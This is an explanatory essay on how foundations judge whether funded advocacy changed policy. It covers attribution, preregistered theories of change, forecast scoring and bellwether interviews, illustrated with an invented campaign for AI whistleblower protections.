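# How Philanthropic Funders Judge Whether Advocacy Changed Policy

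## What advocacy evaluation measures and why policy influence is hard to prove

Advocacy evaluation is the study of whether and how efforts to influence policy made a difference. Its main users are the foundations that fund advocacy and the nonprofits that carry it out. A foundation may want to know whether to renew a grant, or what to tell its board about the last one. Advocates tend to want to know sooner, while a campaign is still running, whether their approach is working or should change. Policy analysts study what a law did after it came into force, while advocacy evaluators study why it passed and what a particular organisation had to do with it.

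*Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017), a review for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), notes that nearly every organisation studying advocacy defines it differently. Its own definition includes any deliberate use of information to change policies, practices or attitudes for people's benefit, so it covers a campaign to get households to wash their hands as well as a campaign for a law. Foundations with policy programmes usually mean the narrower category of policy advocacy, which aims at laws, rules and the officials who make them. This includes trying to stop a bill, and the Harvard Family Research Project's *A User's Guide to Advocacy Evaluation Planning* (2009) lists "policy blocking" alongside policy adoption as a possible goal.

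### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A state legislature is considering a bill on the safety of AI systems. Three nonprofit groups want an amendment that would bar AI companies from dismissing employees who report safety problems to the state. In January a foundation gives Group A $200,000 for research and public education on the issue. Group A publishes a report with draft legal text and briefs the staff of a dozen legislators. Group B organises technology workers to write letters and testify. Group C, a coalition of labour unions, relies on its long acquaintance with the chair of the committee handling the bill.

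A trade association of AI developers opposes the amendment. It argues that existing employment law is enough and that the new protection would expose trade secrets. In April, a senator whose staff Group A had briefed agrees to sponsor the amendment. In May, a newspaper reports that an AI company in the state fired an engineer who had warned managers of a dangerous fault. The committee adopts the amendment in June, and the legislature passes the amended bill in August. Group A then writes to the foundation that its work secured the result.

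### Outputs, outcomes and claims about cause

An output is something an advocate produces or does, such as Group A's report or each of its briefings. An outcome is a change in what someone else does or decides, such as the committee's vote to adopt the amendment. Outputs fill many grant reports because they are easy to count and advocates control them, but a dozen briefings may not change anyone's mind.

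Interim outcomes are changes that occur between the briefings and the vote, on the way to the policy goal. One example is the senator's agreement to sponsor the amendment. The Harvard Family Research Project guide categorizes this kind of change as "new champions", meaning prominent people who take up an issue and argue for it in public. Evaluators track interim outcomes partly out of fairness, since a policy goal can take years to reach and a group that has not yet reached it may still have made progress toward it.

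A theory of change states the steps by which activities should lead to the goal and the assumptions behind those steps. Group A's theory might be that a workable draft will reach legislative staff, the staff will persuade a senator to sponsor it, and the senator will win over the committee. This assumes that legislators were holding back because they lacked a good draft. If they were actually holding back because they feared the trade association, staff could like the report and the later steps still would not happen.

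The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant or the advocate. For Group A, it is the same year with Groups B and C, the trade association and the newspaper all present, but without Group A. Nobody can observe that year, and the others might have acted differently in it. Group B, for example, might have noticed the gap and hired a lawyer to write its own draft.

Attribution is a claim about how much of an outcome an actor caused, compared with what would have happened without that actor (the counterfactual): "Group A raised the chance of the amendment passing from 60 to 70 percent." Contribution is a claim that an actor was one of several real causes, without saying how much difference it made: "The committee worked from Group A's draft, and the draft helped the amendment pass." An actor can contribute while making almost no difference. If Group C had an equally good draft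 ready, Group A still contributed, but the amendment would have passed without it.

Writers on advocacy often reject attribution when they mean sole attribution, the claim that one actor caused a change alone. Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014) distinguished the two in *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy*, a review for the Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a London think tank. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) likewise does not require the intervention to be the only cause. Attribution therefore still makes sense for Group A when Groups B and C are present, though their presence makes the size of Group A's effect hard to determine.

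### From the grant to the work, and from the work to the policy

Unlike Group A, the foundation must judge both whether its grant affected Group A's work and whether that work affected the amendment. Group A's letter covers only the second question. Even if the letter is accurate, the foundation's money may have changed little, because another donor might have paid for the same report, or Group A might have paid for it from its reserves.

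Development agencies make a similar separation. Many of them, according to the OECD glossary, distinguish financial additionality, which concerns money that the market would not otherwise have supplied, from development additionality, which concerns results. A little arithmetic shows why a funder needs both. Suppose there was an even chance that another donor would have stepped in, and that otherwise Group A would have stayed out of the fight. Suppose too that Group A's work raised the amendment's chances by 10 percentage points. The grant then raised them by about 5. (A full accounting would add something back, since the other donor kept its money and may have spent it well.)

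The two links need different evidence. To judge the grant's effect on the work, an evaluator would look at Group A's budget, its other applications and what it was doing before the money came. To judge the work's effect on the policy, the evaluator has to look for evidence in the legislature. Guthrie, Louie and colleagues thought it hard to isolate the effect of any one player in a campaign and harder still to isolate the effect of any one funder. They made this point in *The Challenge of Assessing Policy and Advocacy Activities* (2005), a report for The California Endowment, a large health funder.

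US federal rules restrict foundations' support for lobbying on specific bills, so foundations commonly pay for research or public education while other money covers the lobbying. Guthrie and colleagues concluded that it often makes more sense to evaluate the whole campaign or organisation than the part a foundation funded. That is sensible advice for judging whether the work changed policy, but a foundation that follows it needs to examine separately how its grant affected the work.

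### Why a comparison group rarely works

An evaluator can test a job-training course by randomly choosing which applicants get a place and later comparing the two groups' earnings. If the groups are large enough, chance evens out their other differences, and the gap in earnings estimates the effect of the course. The applicants who weren't chosen represent the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the course. Where random assignment is impossible, the evaluator may be able to build a comparison group statistically. Both methods require many similar units, as Naeve and colleagues explain, and a legislature voting on one amendment is a single unit.

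Other states are hard to use as the comparison, though it may be possible in principle. Advocates choose states where they think they can win, so the states they skip differ from the start. Groups like B and C may also be active in those states, and legislators everywhere can read about the dismissed engineer.

The number of actors also makes influence hard to prove. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that no successful advocacy effort is the work of a single organisation, no matter how many groups claim to have been decisive. Nor can an evaluator easily separate the effects of one group's tactics, such as Group A's publications and briefings, which took place in the same weeks. In *Refining advocacy assessment*, a 2017 ODI paper based on their own casework as evaluators, Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley observed that organisations tend to use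 all their tactics at once instead of trying one after another.

Advocacy campaigns also face opponents who respond to their tactics, unlike programs that treat a disease or teach job skills. Teles and Schmitt recall that flooding Congress with phone calls once showed mass support and got results, but the calls became nearly useless when everyone did it. An effect measured well in one campaign may therefore not carry over to the next. If Group A's briefings work this year, the trade association will probably brief the same staff next year.

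Delay also makes influence hard to prove, because foundations typically make policy grants for one to three years and laws often take longer. The American health care reform of 2010 followed decades of work, including a conspicuous failure in the early 1990s. Campaigners for a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions used much the same strategy for more than ten years, with a great deal of money and business support, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference may have been mostly luck. An evaluator who judged the two campaigns by their results would have drawn strong lessons from what may have been chance.

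Advocates also change their goals. A group may drop a bill when control of the legislature changes hands and pursue a regulation instead, so the targets in its grant agreement no longer match its work. Other goals can't be reached by a set date. Buffardi and colleagues encountered campaigns for "ending preventable deaths" and for access to justice in which four to ten years of effort brought real but incomplete progress, much of it built on work done before the campaign began.

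Perhaps the most stubborn obstacle is that so much advocacy happens in private conversations. Buffardi and colleagues point out that these often leave no record and may involve only two people, each with reasons to describe them in a particular way. An advocacy group has a motive to exaggerate the importance of its meeting with a senator, while the senator may prefer to claim the idea as her own or to credit a group she likes. Because evaluators don't know which way these accounts are biased, they can't easily correct for it. On many issues, the same small circle of people also moves between government, nonprofits and funders, so there are few outsiders who can check a story.

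Some experiments are still possible. Tsui and colleagues describe a trial of different versions of a policy brief, and an American study that compared alcohol-related road accidents in communities with and without media advocacy. They also acknowledge that the counterfactual may be clear on a niche issue with only a few actors. Experiments can test a step within a theory of change. For example, Group A could send its report to a random half of the legislature's offices and compare how many offices in each half asked for a briefing. The group would learn something about its reports but very little about why the amendment passed.

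Evaluators have to reason in some other way about what caused the passage itself. They can look for regularities, where a cause and an effect repeatedly occur together, but one senator's decision after one meeting is weak evidence of a pattern. They can look for causes that produce an effect only in combination, as when leaking gas and a lit cigarette start a fire. Group A's draft and the May scandal may have been such a combination. Or evaluators can trace the mechanism step by step within the single case. Tsui and colleagues judge this last approach very effective for advocacy, and it underlies both contribution analysis and process tracing.

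### How the field grew, and what its reviewers found

British aid organisations and donors began looking for ways to evaluate advocacy in the mid-1990s. In the United States, the push came from foundations. The Alliance for Justice, an association of advocacy groups, and the Rosenberg Foundation set out in 2002 to give funders a practical tool. Egbert and Hoechstetter recall in *Evaluating Nonprofit Advocacy Simply an Oxymoron* that they had little research or method to draw on. Three years later, Guthrie and colleagues interviewed 20 evaluation experts and concluded that advocacy evaluation was not yet a real field. They recommended that funders and grantees agree on a theory of change and benchmarks at the start of a grant, instead of reconstructing events at the end.

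The field took shape quickly after that. In 2007, members of the American Evaluation Association formed an interest group on advocacy and policy change, and the consulting firm Organizational Research Services produced *A Guide to Measuring Advocacy and Policy* for the Annie E. Casey Foundation. The Harvard Family Research Project devoted an issue of its periodical, *The Evaluation Exchange*, to the subject, with funding from the Casey Foundation, The California Endowment, The Atlantic Philanthropies and others. *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* (Coffman and Reed, 2009), a brief published by The California Endowment, presented four techniques designed for advocacy, including interviews with influential insiders about where the policy agenda is heading.

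The *User's Guide* of the same year stated the aim that most advocacy evaluators shared by then, which was to make a credible and defensible case that advocates had contributed to a policy outcome rather than to prove that they had caused it.

Not everyone welcomed the new discipline. William Schambra, who had worked for a decade at the Bradley Foundation, told an audience in 2008 that the foundation had never produced a single theory of change, though some people considered it an effective policy advocate. Teles and Schmitt wanted to keep evaluation, but they called it a craft of trained judgment and advised funders to assess whole portfolios and the long-run capacity of organisations rather than single projects. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* later offered a more structured framework of nine conditions for success, from effective champions to favourable timing.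 The framework can help a funder choose between campaigns, but it can't show who was responsible for a campaign's success.

By the time of the later reviews, evaluators had many tools. Tsui and colleagues catalogued about 15 frameworks for understanding policy change and 20 methods for assessing it, and were fairly optimistic that evaluators could measure influence. They also reported sharp disagreement over what counts as adequate evidence, with some people accepting only experiments or close substitutes and others finding value in anecdote.

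For a 3ie review, Naeve and colleagues searched five databases for studies published since 1995 that had used random assignment or a statistical substitute for it. All 56 studies that met their criteria dealt with attempts to change the behaviour of individuals or groups, such as voting or handwashing, and none concerned a campaign to change policy. The search admitted only designs that need many units; one American study of political participation covered 180,002 people. Campaigns for a single law therefore had little chance of appearing, and their absence should not count as evidence that policy advocacy fails. The result does show that claims of policy influence rest almost entirely on other kinds of evidence, chiefly interviews and documents.

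Naeve and colleagues conclude that advocacy evaluators often accept less certainty about impact than evaluators in other fields would, because ruling out every other explanation is difficult and sometimes impossible. They also warn that "contribution" does not mean "likely attribution". Suppose an evaluator could show rigorously that the joint campaign of Groups A, B and C won the amendment, and could show from the documents that Group A supplied the draft. The evaluator would still not know whether Group A's involvement made the campaign more effective.

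## Recording the theory of change before the grant starts

An evaluator who arrives in August, after the amendment has passed, will hear Group A explain how its work led to the vote. Once everyone knows the outcome, it is easy to fit a plausible chain of steps to it. Ex ante registration means recording a dated theory of change, with predictions, before anyone knows the results. It preserves what the group and the foundation expected in January, which nobody can reliably reconstruct in August, though it can't show what would have happened without Group A. Because the record includes dates and probabilities, an evaluator can later check the theory and mark parts of it wrong.

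### What a useful record contains

The record starts with the causal chain and its assumptions. Most of the links should describe what other people will do differently, since a chain of only reports and briefings is a work plan. Each prediction should include a probability, a date and an event that an outsider could observe. "A legislator agrees to sponsor the amendment by 30 April" is specific enough, unlike "growing support for the amendment". The record should also describe the evidence that would count against the theory and set rules for logging later changes.

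Group A's record, invented like the rest of the example, could fit on one page. Its entry for 15 January might read:

> We want the legislature to pass a bill by 31 August that bars AI companies from dismissing employees who report safety problems to the state. We will publish a report with draft legal text in February and brief the staff of a dozen legislators by the end of March. Staff will take the draft to their legislators, and one legislator will sponsor it as an amendment and win over the committee. We assume that legislators have held back because they lack a workable draft, not because they fear the trade association, and that nobody else is writing a draft. We will conclude that this theory was wrong if staff like the draft but no legislator will sponsor it, or if the committee adopts a text written elsewhere, even if the bill then passes. We will log every change to the theory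 with its date and our reason, and leave this version unedited.

| Prediction | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A legislator agrees to sponsor the amendment | 30 April | 70% |
| The trade association drops its opposition | 31 May | 30% |
| The committee votes on the amendment | 31 May | 90% |
| The committee adopts the amendment | 30 June | 40% |
| The legislature passes a bill containing it | 31 August | 30% |

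The third paragraph matters most because, without it, Group A could treat the passing of any similar text as proof that its theory was right. It would help if the foundation's programme officer wrote down a separate set of probabilities, since a group applying for money has reason to sound hopeful.

### What registration prevents

Registration mainly prevents people from rewriting the goal after they know the result. Suppose the committee had rejected the amendment in June and its chair had promised a study instead. Group A could have told the foundation that it had always aimed to start a serious debate, and it might even have come to believe this. With the January record, the foundation could still value the study, but it would count it as an unplanned result of a campaign that missed its goal.

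Registration also limits a group's freedom to choose its successes afterwards. Ten possible interim outcomes, such as a friendly editorial or a hearing, might each have a 20 percent chance of happening whatever Group A does. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, so a group that picks its milestones at the end of the year will probably have one to report even if its work had no effect.

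The corresponding practice in science is preregistration, in which researchers post their hypotheses and methods in a public archive before collecting data. In *Preregistering qualitative research*, Haven and Van Grootel (2019) explain it by distinguishing predictions, made before an event, from "postdictions", made after seeing it. They consider postdictions a good source of new ideas, but harmful when researchers present them as predictions.

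There is only weak evidence that preregistration protects people from hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as predictable once it is known, though its advocates often say it does. Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 conference poster presenters how expected their results seemed, and the answers had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether they had preregistered, as Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. A dated probability is still useful because a foundation can look up what it thought in January instead of trusting its memory.

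Registering a plan also does not ensure that anyone follows it. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (2025), by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 300 published psychology papers with their preregistrations and found that researchers often departed from their plans without disclosing it. The study also matched 193 of the papers with papers that had no preregistration, and the two groups did not differ in their share of statistically significant results or in the size of the effects they reported. If preregistration had stopped researchers from trying analyses until one gave a significant result, both figures should have been lower in the preregistered group. Legislative campaigns are very different from psychology experiments, but a recorded theory of change probably also restrains a grantee only if someone compares it with the final report.

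### The dispute over qualitative research

Preregistration was developed for studies that test hypotheses with numbers, while evidence about advocacy comes mostly from interviews and documents. Haven and Van Grootel argue that it can suit such material too, and they answer three objections. The first is that qualitative researchers usually set out to generate a theory, so they may have no hypothesis to register, but every study has aims and expectations that researchers can write down. The second is that they change their methods as they learn, and they can record those changes. The third is that their findings depend on their own interpretation, which no advance plan can standardise, but a reader can judge an interpretation better after seeing the assumptions the researcher started with.

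Haven later worked with a larger team on a standard form, described in *Preregistering Qualitative Research* (2020). Haven, Errington and colleagues invited 295 qualitative researchers to comment on a draft over two rounds, and 48 took part. The final form has 13 items, from research aims to the criteria for ending data collection. The panel rejected several items about hypotheses as relevant only to a minority of studies, such as those that use process tracing, so hypotheses and the evidence against them are now optional on the form. A foundation's evaluation of advocacy belongs to that minority, so if Group A used the form, it would need to fill in those optional parts with care.

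In *The Bayesian foundations of iterative research in qualitative social science*, Fairfield and Charman (2018) reject preregistration for qualitative research altogether. They treat a probability as the degree of belief that the available information justifies. On this view, evidence counts equally whether a researcher saw it before or after thinking of the explanation. Suppose the committee's amendment repeats an odd phrase from Group A's report. The phrase is equally good evidence that the committee used the report whether Group A predicted the borrowing in January or noticed it in August. Fairfield and Charman think researchers can guard against bias by explicitly comparing rival explanations and discussing the observations that don't fit.

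Fairfield and Charman seem to be right about the phrase. But a foundation also wants to know whether Group A achieved what it set out to do, and for that it needs the original goal. It also relies on the grantee for much of its evidence, and the grantee can leave out whatever is unhelpful. If Group A lists its predictions in January, it has to report on events it might otherwise have left out, such as the trade association's refusal to drop its opposition. Fairfield and Charman's argument therefore limits what registration can add to testing explanations, but the case for recording goals and forecasts remains largely intact.

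Other critics object to the pressure to register. Rubin also reports a 2026 editorial by the psychologist Heidi Levitt, who argued that being able to register a qualitative study does not show that doing so serves the researcher's purposes. The same caution applies to small grants. A foundation that required a full research protocol from every grantee would receive a lot of paperwork, and most of its grantees would benefit little.

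### Changing the plan openly

Advocates object that they have to adapt. A group that kept to its January plan after a scandal in May would be doing its job badly, and a funder that punished every departure from the plan would encourage that. Haven and Van Grootel address the same worry among researchers by treating the registration as a "living document" that the researcher freezes more than once. Each version stays on file, so a reader can follow how the plan developed.

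Group A should add an entry after the newspaper story about the dismissed engineer. On 20 May it might write that public anger now gives legislators a reason to act that its theory didn't include, that it will send its draft to reporters as well as staff, and that it is raising its forecast of passage from 30 to 55 percent. When the bill passes in August, an evaluator can see that Group A thought the scandal had changed the odds more than anything the group had done since January. If the group had waited until August to write its theory of change, it might well have left the engineer out.

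A group could raise its forecast to 95 percent just before the vote and then claim to have foreseen the result. An evaluator should therefore assess the original predictions as well as the revised ones, and give little credit for revisions made after the outcome was clear.

Experience with the researchers' form suggests that people change their plans and seldom explain why. *Preregistration in Qualitative Research* compares 214 registrations made on the form with the resulting publications. At least one thing had changed in 99 percent of the pairs, though many of the changes were only to wording. About a quarter of the changes were adaptations to what researchers found in the field. Only 18.6 percent of cases included an explicit justification. These figures suggest that registration doesn't stop people from adapting their plans, but that a foundation that wants reasons will have to ask for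 them, perhaps in a short quarterly call during which the grantee updates the log.

### What existing registries accept

Most evaluation registries were built for a different kind of study. 3ie's *RIDIE*, a registry of impact evaluations in international development, accepts studies that use a counterfactual to estimate effects in low- and middle-income countries. Group A meets neither condition because it works in an American state and has no comparison group. The American Economic Association's registry is for randomised trials. Some funders do expect their grantees to register. The Global Innovation Fund's *Research Transparency and Ethics Guidelines 2021*, for instance, call for registration before any experiment the fund supports begins, but this applies to studies of programmes, not to an advocate's plan for changing a law.

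The Open Science Framework, a public archive, is more accommodating. It hosts the qualitative form that Haven and colleagues developed, which an evaluator following Group A's campaign as a case study could use. The Center for Open Science, which runs the archive, lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years, longer than most policy grants last. Group A's evaluator could register the theory of change in January and release it after the vote, with the original date attached, so the trade association would not see during the campaign where Group A planned to go next.

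It is unclear whether any funder keeps a public register of theories of change for its advocacy grants. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health grants, has something similar. It publishes pages about its grants, some with dated forecasts, and links to them from a database. In 2024 it also began posting some of its forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and announced $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments (GiveWell, 2024).

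A published forecast can fall far short of a theory of change. In March 2021, on one of these pages, for an alcohol policy grant, GiveWell (2021) gave an 80 percent chance that it would grant more than $1 million to the public health organisation Vital Strategies by the end of the year. That December, GiveWell recommended $15 million for a consortium working on alcohol policy, with Vital Strategies administering the money, so the forecast appears to have come true. But because the forecast was about GiveWell's own next decision, a reader could not use it to check whether any government had changed its alcohol laws, or whether GiveWell had expected one to.

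### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

The closest documented practice is an internal one at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large American funder of AI safety and many other causes. When its staff recommend a grant, their write-up has an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and a date. After approval the predictions go into a database, and staff later mark them true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the results across all the funder's causes.

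By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 743 of these as true or false. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, often because the grant was still active and staff would score them when they considered renewal. Staff had set aside the remaining 115 without a verdict, for reasons that included vague wording and the effort needed to find out whether the prediction had come true.

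Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Three of Group A's forecasts came due by the end of May. The group put the probability of finding a sponsor at 0.7, and a senator agreed in April. It put the probability of the trade association dropping its opposition at 0.3, and the association did not. It put the probability of a committee vote by 31 May at 0.9, but the vote did not happen until June. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.33. Group A would have done better by answering 0.5 each time,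 which would have averaged 0.25. Most of its penalty comes from the confident forecast of a committee vote, which missed by a few weeks.

The two later forecasts make the score worse. Group A gave committee adoption a probability of 0.4 and passage 0.3. Both happened, which adds squared gaps of 0.36 and 0.49 and raises the average to 0.37. The campaign's success worsened the group's score because a Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts, not the quality of advocacy. A funder that rewarded good scores would therefore reward grantees for choosing safe goals.

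Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, modestly better than 0.25. Its staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a certain probability happened about that often. Of the forecasts between 60 and 70 percent, 66 percent came true. Staff were weaker at resolution, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. If about half of all predictions come true, someone who answers 50 percent every time will be well calibrated but have no resolution. Prieto put the funder's resolution at 0.037 out of a maximum of 0.25, and suggested it was low because staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

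The most confident forecasts did badly. Staff gave eight events a more than 90 percent chance, and only five happened. With so few forecasts that rate is rough, but a forecaster who was really right nine times in ten would miss three or more out of eight only about 4 percent of the time. Foundations therefore have reason to be suspicious when a grant write-up treats a political result as nearly certain.

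Some of the accuracy may come from how staff chose and scored their questions. The investigator who made a prediction usually scored it too, often based on what the grantee reported. Prieto acknowledged that investigators might choose easy questions or interpret ambiguous results in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. One prediction was that a grantee would "play a lead role" in winning more than 20 new corporate commitments to stop using eggs from caged hens. Commitments are easy to count, but someone has to decide what counts as a lead role, and here that was probably the person who had recommended the grant. A foundation could reduce the problem by asking a colleague with no stake in the grant to score the predictions.

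Prieto's examples also include forecasts about hiring staff and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Such forecasts can help a funder manage its grants, but they concern early steps in a theory of change, or no step at all. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well staff could predict a change in policy.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a newer set of figures. In a later post about its forecasting programme, it wrote that its internal forecasting would be "less public", with occasional publications such as Prieto's review.

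### Why a correct forecast does not prove causation

Group A predicted in January that a legislator would sponsor the amendment by 30 April, and one did. This shows that the group understood the legislature or was lucky, but not that it caused the sponsorship. The trade association's lobbyist could have made the same forecast without having caused it either. Perhaps Group C had already persuaded the senator through its friendship with the committee chair.

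Prieto concedes the same point in the review. One reason it lists for forecasting is that a funder may never learn whether its grant caused a grantee's success, but can at least check whether events turned out as staff predicted. Forecast scores are a substitute for direct knowledge of impact, which is hard to get. They show whether a funder's expectations deserve trust, and a funder with inaccurate expectations will probably choose poor grants.

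Some predictions, if they come true, are stronger evidence than others that a group influenced policy. Group A could have predicted that the committee would use its definition of a safety report. That would be unlikely if Group A's draft had no influence, whereas a senator might sponsor the amendment for many reasons. A good record includes several predictions like the one about the definition, which evaluators later check against the evidence using contribution analysis.

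The record could also include a counterfactual forecast. Group A might estimate a 30 percent chance of passage with its campaign and 20 percent without it. The foundation most wants to know the 10-point difference, but it can check only the first estimate against an outcome. A funder with many grants could partly address this by also forecasting outcomes for the projects it turns down and checking whether its "without our money" estimates were accurate for those. Rejected projects differ from funded ones, so this would test the funder's general judgment but wouldn't show what any particular grant achieved.

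### What Coefficient Giving asks applicants to state in advance

Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI governance work, put the theory of change first among the criteria in its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 25 January 2026. Applicants needed a plausible strategy for making global catastrophes from AI less likely or less severe, and the strategy had to justify the activities they wanted money for. The call covered policy development among other subjects, so a group drafting legal text might have applied.

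The funder also considers the applicant's track record and strategic judgment, and whether the budget is reasonable for the project's goals. In assessing project risks, it looks for applicants who have identified the main ways their project could fail or do harm, and who can tell serious risks from minor ones. Identifying these risks comes close to naming the evidence that would count against a theory of change, although an applicant could list risks without committing to any test of whether they had occurred.

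The published criteria do not mention dated predictions or probabilities. The funder may ask for them in the full proposal form, but under the system Prieto described, its own investigators wrote forecasts in documents that applicants and the public did not see. For a first grant, Coefficient Giving typically prefers to give between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider renewal when it has more evidence of success. If neither side has defined success in writing beforehand, they will have to do so when the grantee is asking for more money.

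## Bellwether interviews and other ways to measure political attention

Group A's January record lists events that an outsider could observe, such as a senator agreeing to sponsor the amendment. It doesn't show how much influential people in the state capital care about whistleblower protection for employees who report safety problems. Their interest can change months before a vote. Legislators have time for only a few issues in a session, so a foundation deciding on a renewal halfway through a campaign may want to know whether people have started talking about this one.

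The best-known tool for measuring political attention is the bellwether interview. A bellwether is an influential, well-informed person, and evaluators treat that person's view of the policy agenda as a sign of where it is heading. Coffman and Reed divide the method into five steps, most of them standard in expert interviews. The method differs in whom the evaluator chooses and how little the evaluator tells them beforehand.

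### How a bellwether study works

The evaluator first picks categories of people whose opinions matter on the issue, such as policymakers, journalists, business leaders and think-tank researchers. The evaluator then sets criteria for individuals, such as a balance of parties and regions, and subject experts nominate people who fit. At least half of the sample should have no special connection to the issue. A lawyer who represents whistleblowers will probably name whistleblower protection as a priority whatever Group A does, but if the head of the state hospital association names it, the issue has probably gained attention beyond the people who usually follow it.

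Evaluations of policy grants often rely on people much closer to the work than bellwethers are. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), which was not a bellwether study, drew on interviews with 35 people: 15 grantees, 7 advisers or foundation staff, 4 funders, and 9 other experts and leaders in the field. People like these can explain how a campaign worked from the inside, but they are a poor source on whether anyone outside the field was paying attention.

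When setting up the interviews, the evaluator tells interviewees the general subject but not the specific one. Group A's evaluator might truthfully say that the conversation will be about the state's policy priorities for the year. An official who knew the interview was about AI whistleblowers might read up on them the night before, or mention them first to be helpful. The invitation should also come from the evaluator, because a letter from a foundation known for its work on AI safety would reveal the subject.

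The interview moves from broad questions to narrow ones. The evaluator first asks which three issues are at the top of the policy agenda. The evaluator later names the policy and asks how familiar the interviewee is with it, who its main advocates and opponents are, whether the state should adopt it soon, and how likely adoption is within five years. Each question reveals more about the evaluator's interest, so only the answers given before the evaluator names the policy count as unprompted.

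A foundation that registers forecasts can also use the question about likelihood to get an outside estimate. Group A put the chance of passage at 30 percent in January. If the evaluator asked 20 bellwethers for the percentage chance of passage by the same August deadline, the foundation could compare their answers with the group's forecast.

Finally, the evaluator codes the answers, which means sorting them into categories and counting them. This requires rules for deciding, for example, whether "tech workers who speak up" counts as naming whistleblower protection (probably yes) and whether "AI safety" does (probably no). The evaluator should write these rules before the first interview, and the coder should not know which round a transcript comes from. Coders can also look for the advocates' own arguments and phrases in answers from later rounds. They can also record whether people who name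 the issue support or oppose it, since a lobbyist who lists whistleblower protection as the session's biggest threat is also paying attention to it.

### What two published studies found

The Harvard Family Research Project invented the bellwether interview for its evaluation of a ten-year programme in which the David and Lucile Packard Foundation sought preschool for every three- and four-year-old in California. The evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, including 30 who worked at the local level. None of the bellwethers received Packard money. *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* lists the six groups they came from: policymakers, advocates, researchers, the media, business and funders. The bellwethers knew that the interview would be about education policy for California's children, but not that it would be about preschool. The evaluators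 first asked them to name the top three issues on the state's whole agenda, not just those about children.

The evaluators also asked which messages and advocacy tactics people remembered, and Packard and its grantees used the answers to adjust their strategy. At the programme's midpoint, Coffman, Weiss and colleagues (2009), in *Preschool for California's Children*, reported that preschool was firmly on the state's policy agenda and that policymakers, whose support had been only nominal, now supported expanding it. The interviews alone do not support that conclusion; the Harvard Family Research Project also used media tracking, policy tracking, ratings of policymakers and reports from grantees.

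A second study measured an organisation's reputation more than an issue's place on the agenda. First Focus, a new group lobbying in Washington for children, hired evaluators who interviewed federal policymakers, advocates, associations and researchers between May and September 2007. According to First Focus' *A Rising Resource* (2008), the group ranked second when interviewees named the main voices on tax and budget policy for children and families, and a majority called its work credible.

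First Focus described the results as a strong indication that its awareness and influence had increased. But this was its first round of interviews, and the group called the data a baseline. The claim about awareness is plausible, since the group was new and hardly anyone can have known of it a few years earlier. The claim about influence has much less support, because the interviewees were all closely involved in children's policy, and being well known among them is different from changing what Congress does. First Focus planned to repeat the survey after one or two years with the same mix of people. A later memo, First Focus on Children's *Who Speaks for Children*, again reports that leaders see the group as a prominent voice.

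It is unclear whether anyone has published a bellwether study of AI policy. Nothing in the method rules one out, but in a state where only a handful of officials follow AI closely, evaluators would find it harder to fill the half of the sample that is connected to the issue than the half that isn't.

### Three mentions, then nine

Suppose Group A's evaluator interviews 20 bellwethers in January, and three name whistleblower protection unprompted. In the first week of June, before the committee votes, the evaluator interviews 20 others, and nine name it, an increase from 15 to 45 percent.

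With samples this small, the difference could be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups, calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If all 40 transcripts were shuffled and dealt at random into two piles of 20, the 12 that mention whistleblower protection would split 9 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 8 percent of the time. This is a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. Many researchers would call the result inconclusive because it is above the customary threshold of 0.05, but a foundation can reasonably treat it as modest evidence that attention rose.

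The result also depends on how the coder treated single ambiguous answers. Accepting one more in June, making it ten, would have lowered the p-value to about 0.04, while accepting one more in January instead, making it four against nine, would have raised it to 0.18. With 40 interviews in each round and the same percentages, the p-value would have been about 0.007, and a single doubtful transcript would hardly matter. The test also assumes that the two samples differ only by chance. If the June sample happened to include more people who follow technology, that alone could explain the rise.

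Even a clear rise in attention would not show who caused it. Every bellwether could have read the May newspaper story about the dismissed engineer. Groups B and C were campaigning in the same months, and the bill was moving toward a vote, which makes people talk about its contents. Asking interviewees where they heard about the issue would help a little, but people are often wrong about where they picked up an idea. Asking them to name the main advocates is also a weak guide, because Group B's public testimony is much more visible than Group A's private briefings of staff.

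A flat result also wouldn't prove that Group A had failed. Its theory was that staff would take a workable draft to their legislators, which could happen with few people outside the committee noticing. Bellwether interviews suit campaigns that aim to push an issue up the agenda, but a quiet drafting effort may not need the attention they measure.

### What a baseline and a comparison issue add

The January round is the baseline. An evaluator who started in June would find nine mentions in 20 interviews, and Group A could claim credit for all nine, although the January interviews suggest that some people already had the issue in mind. With the baseline, the evaluator can measure the size of the change but can't separate its causes.

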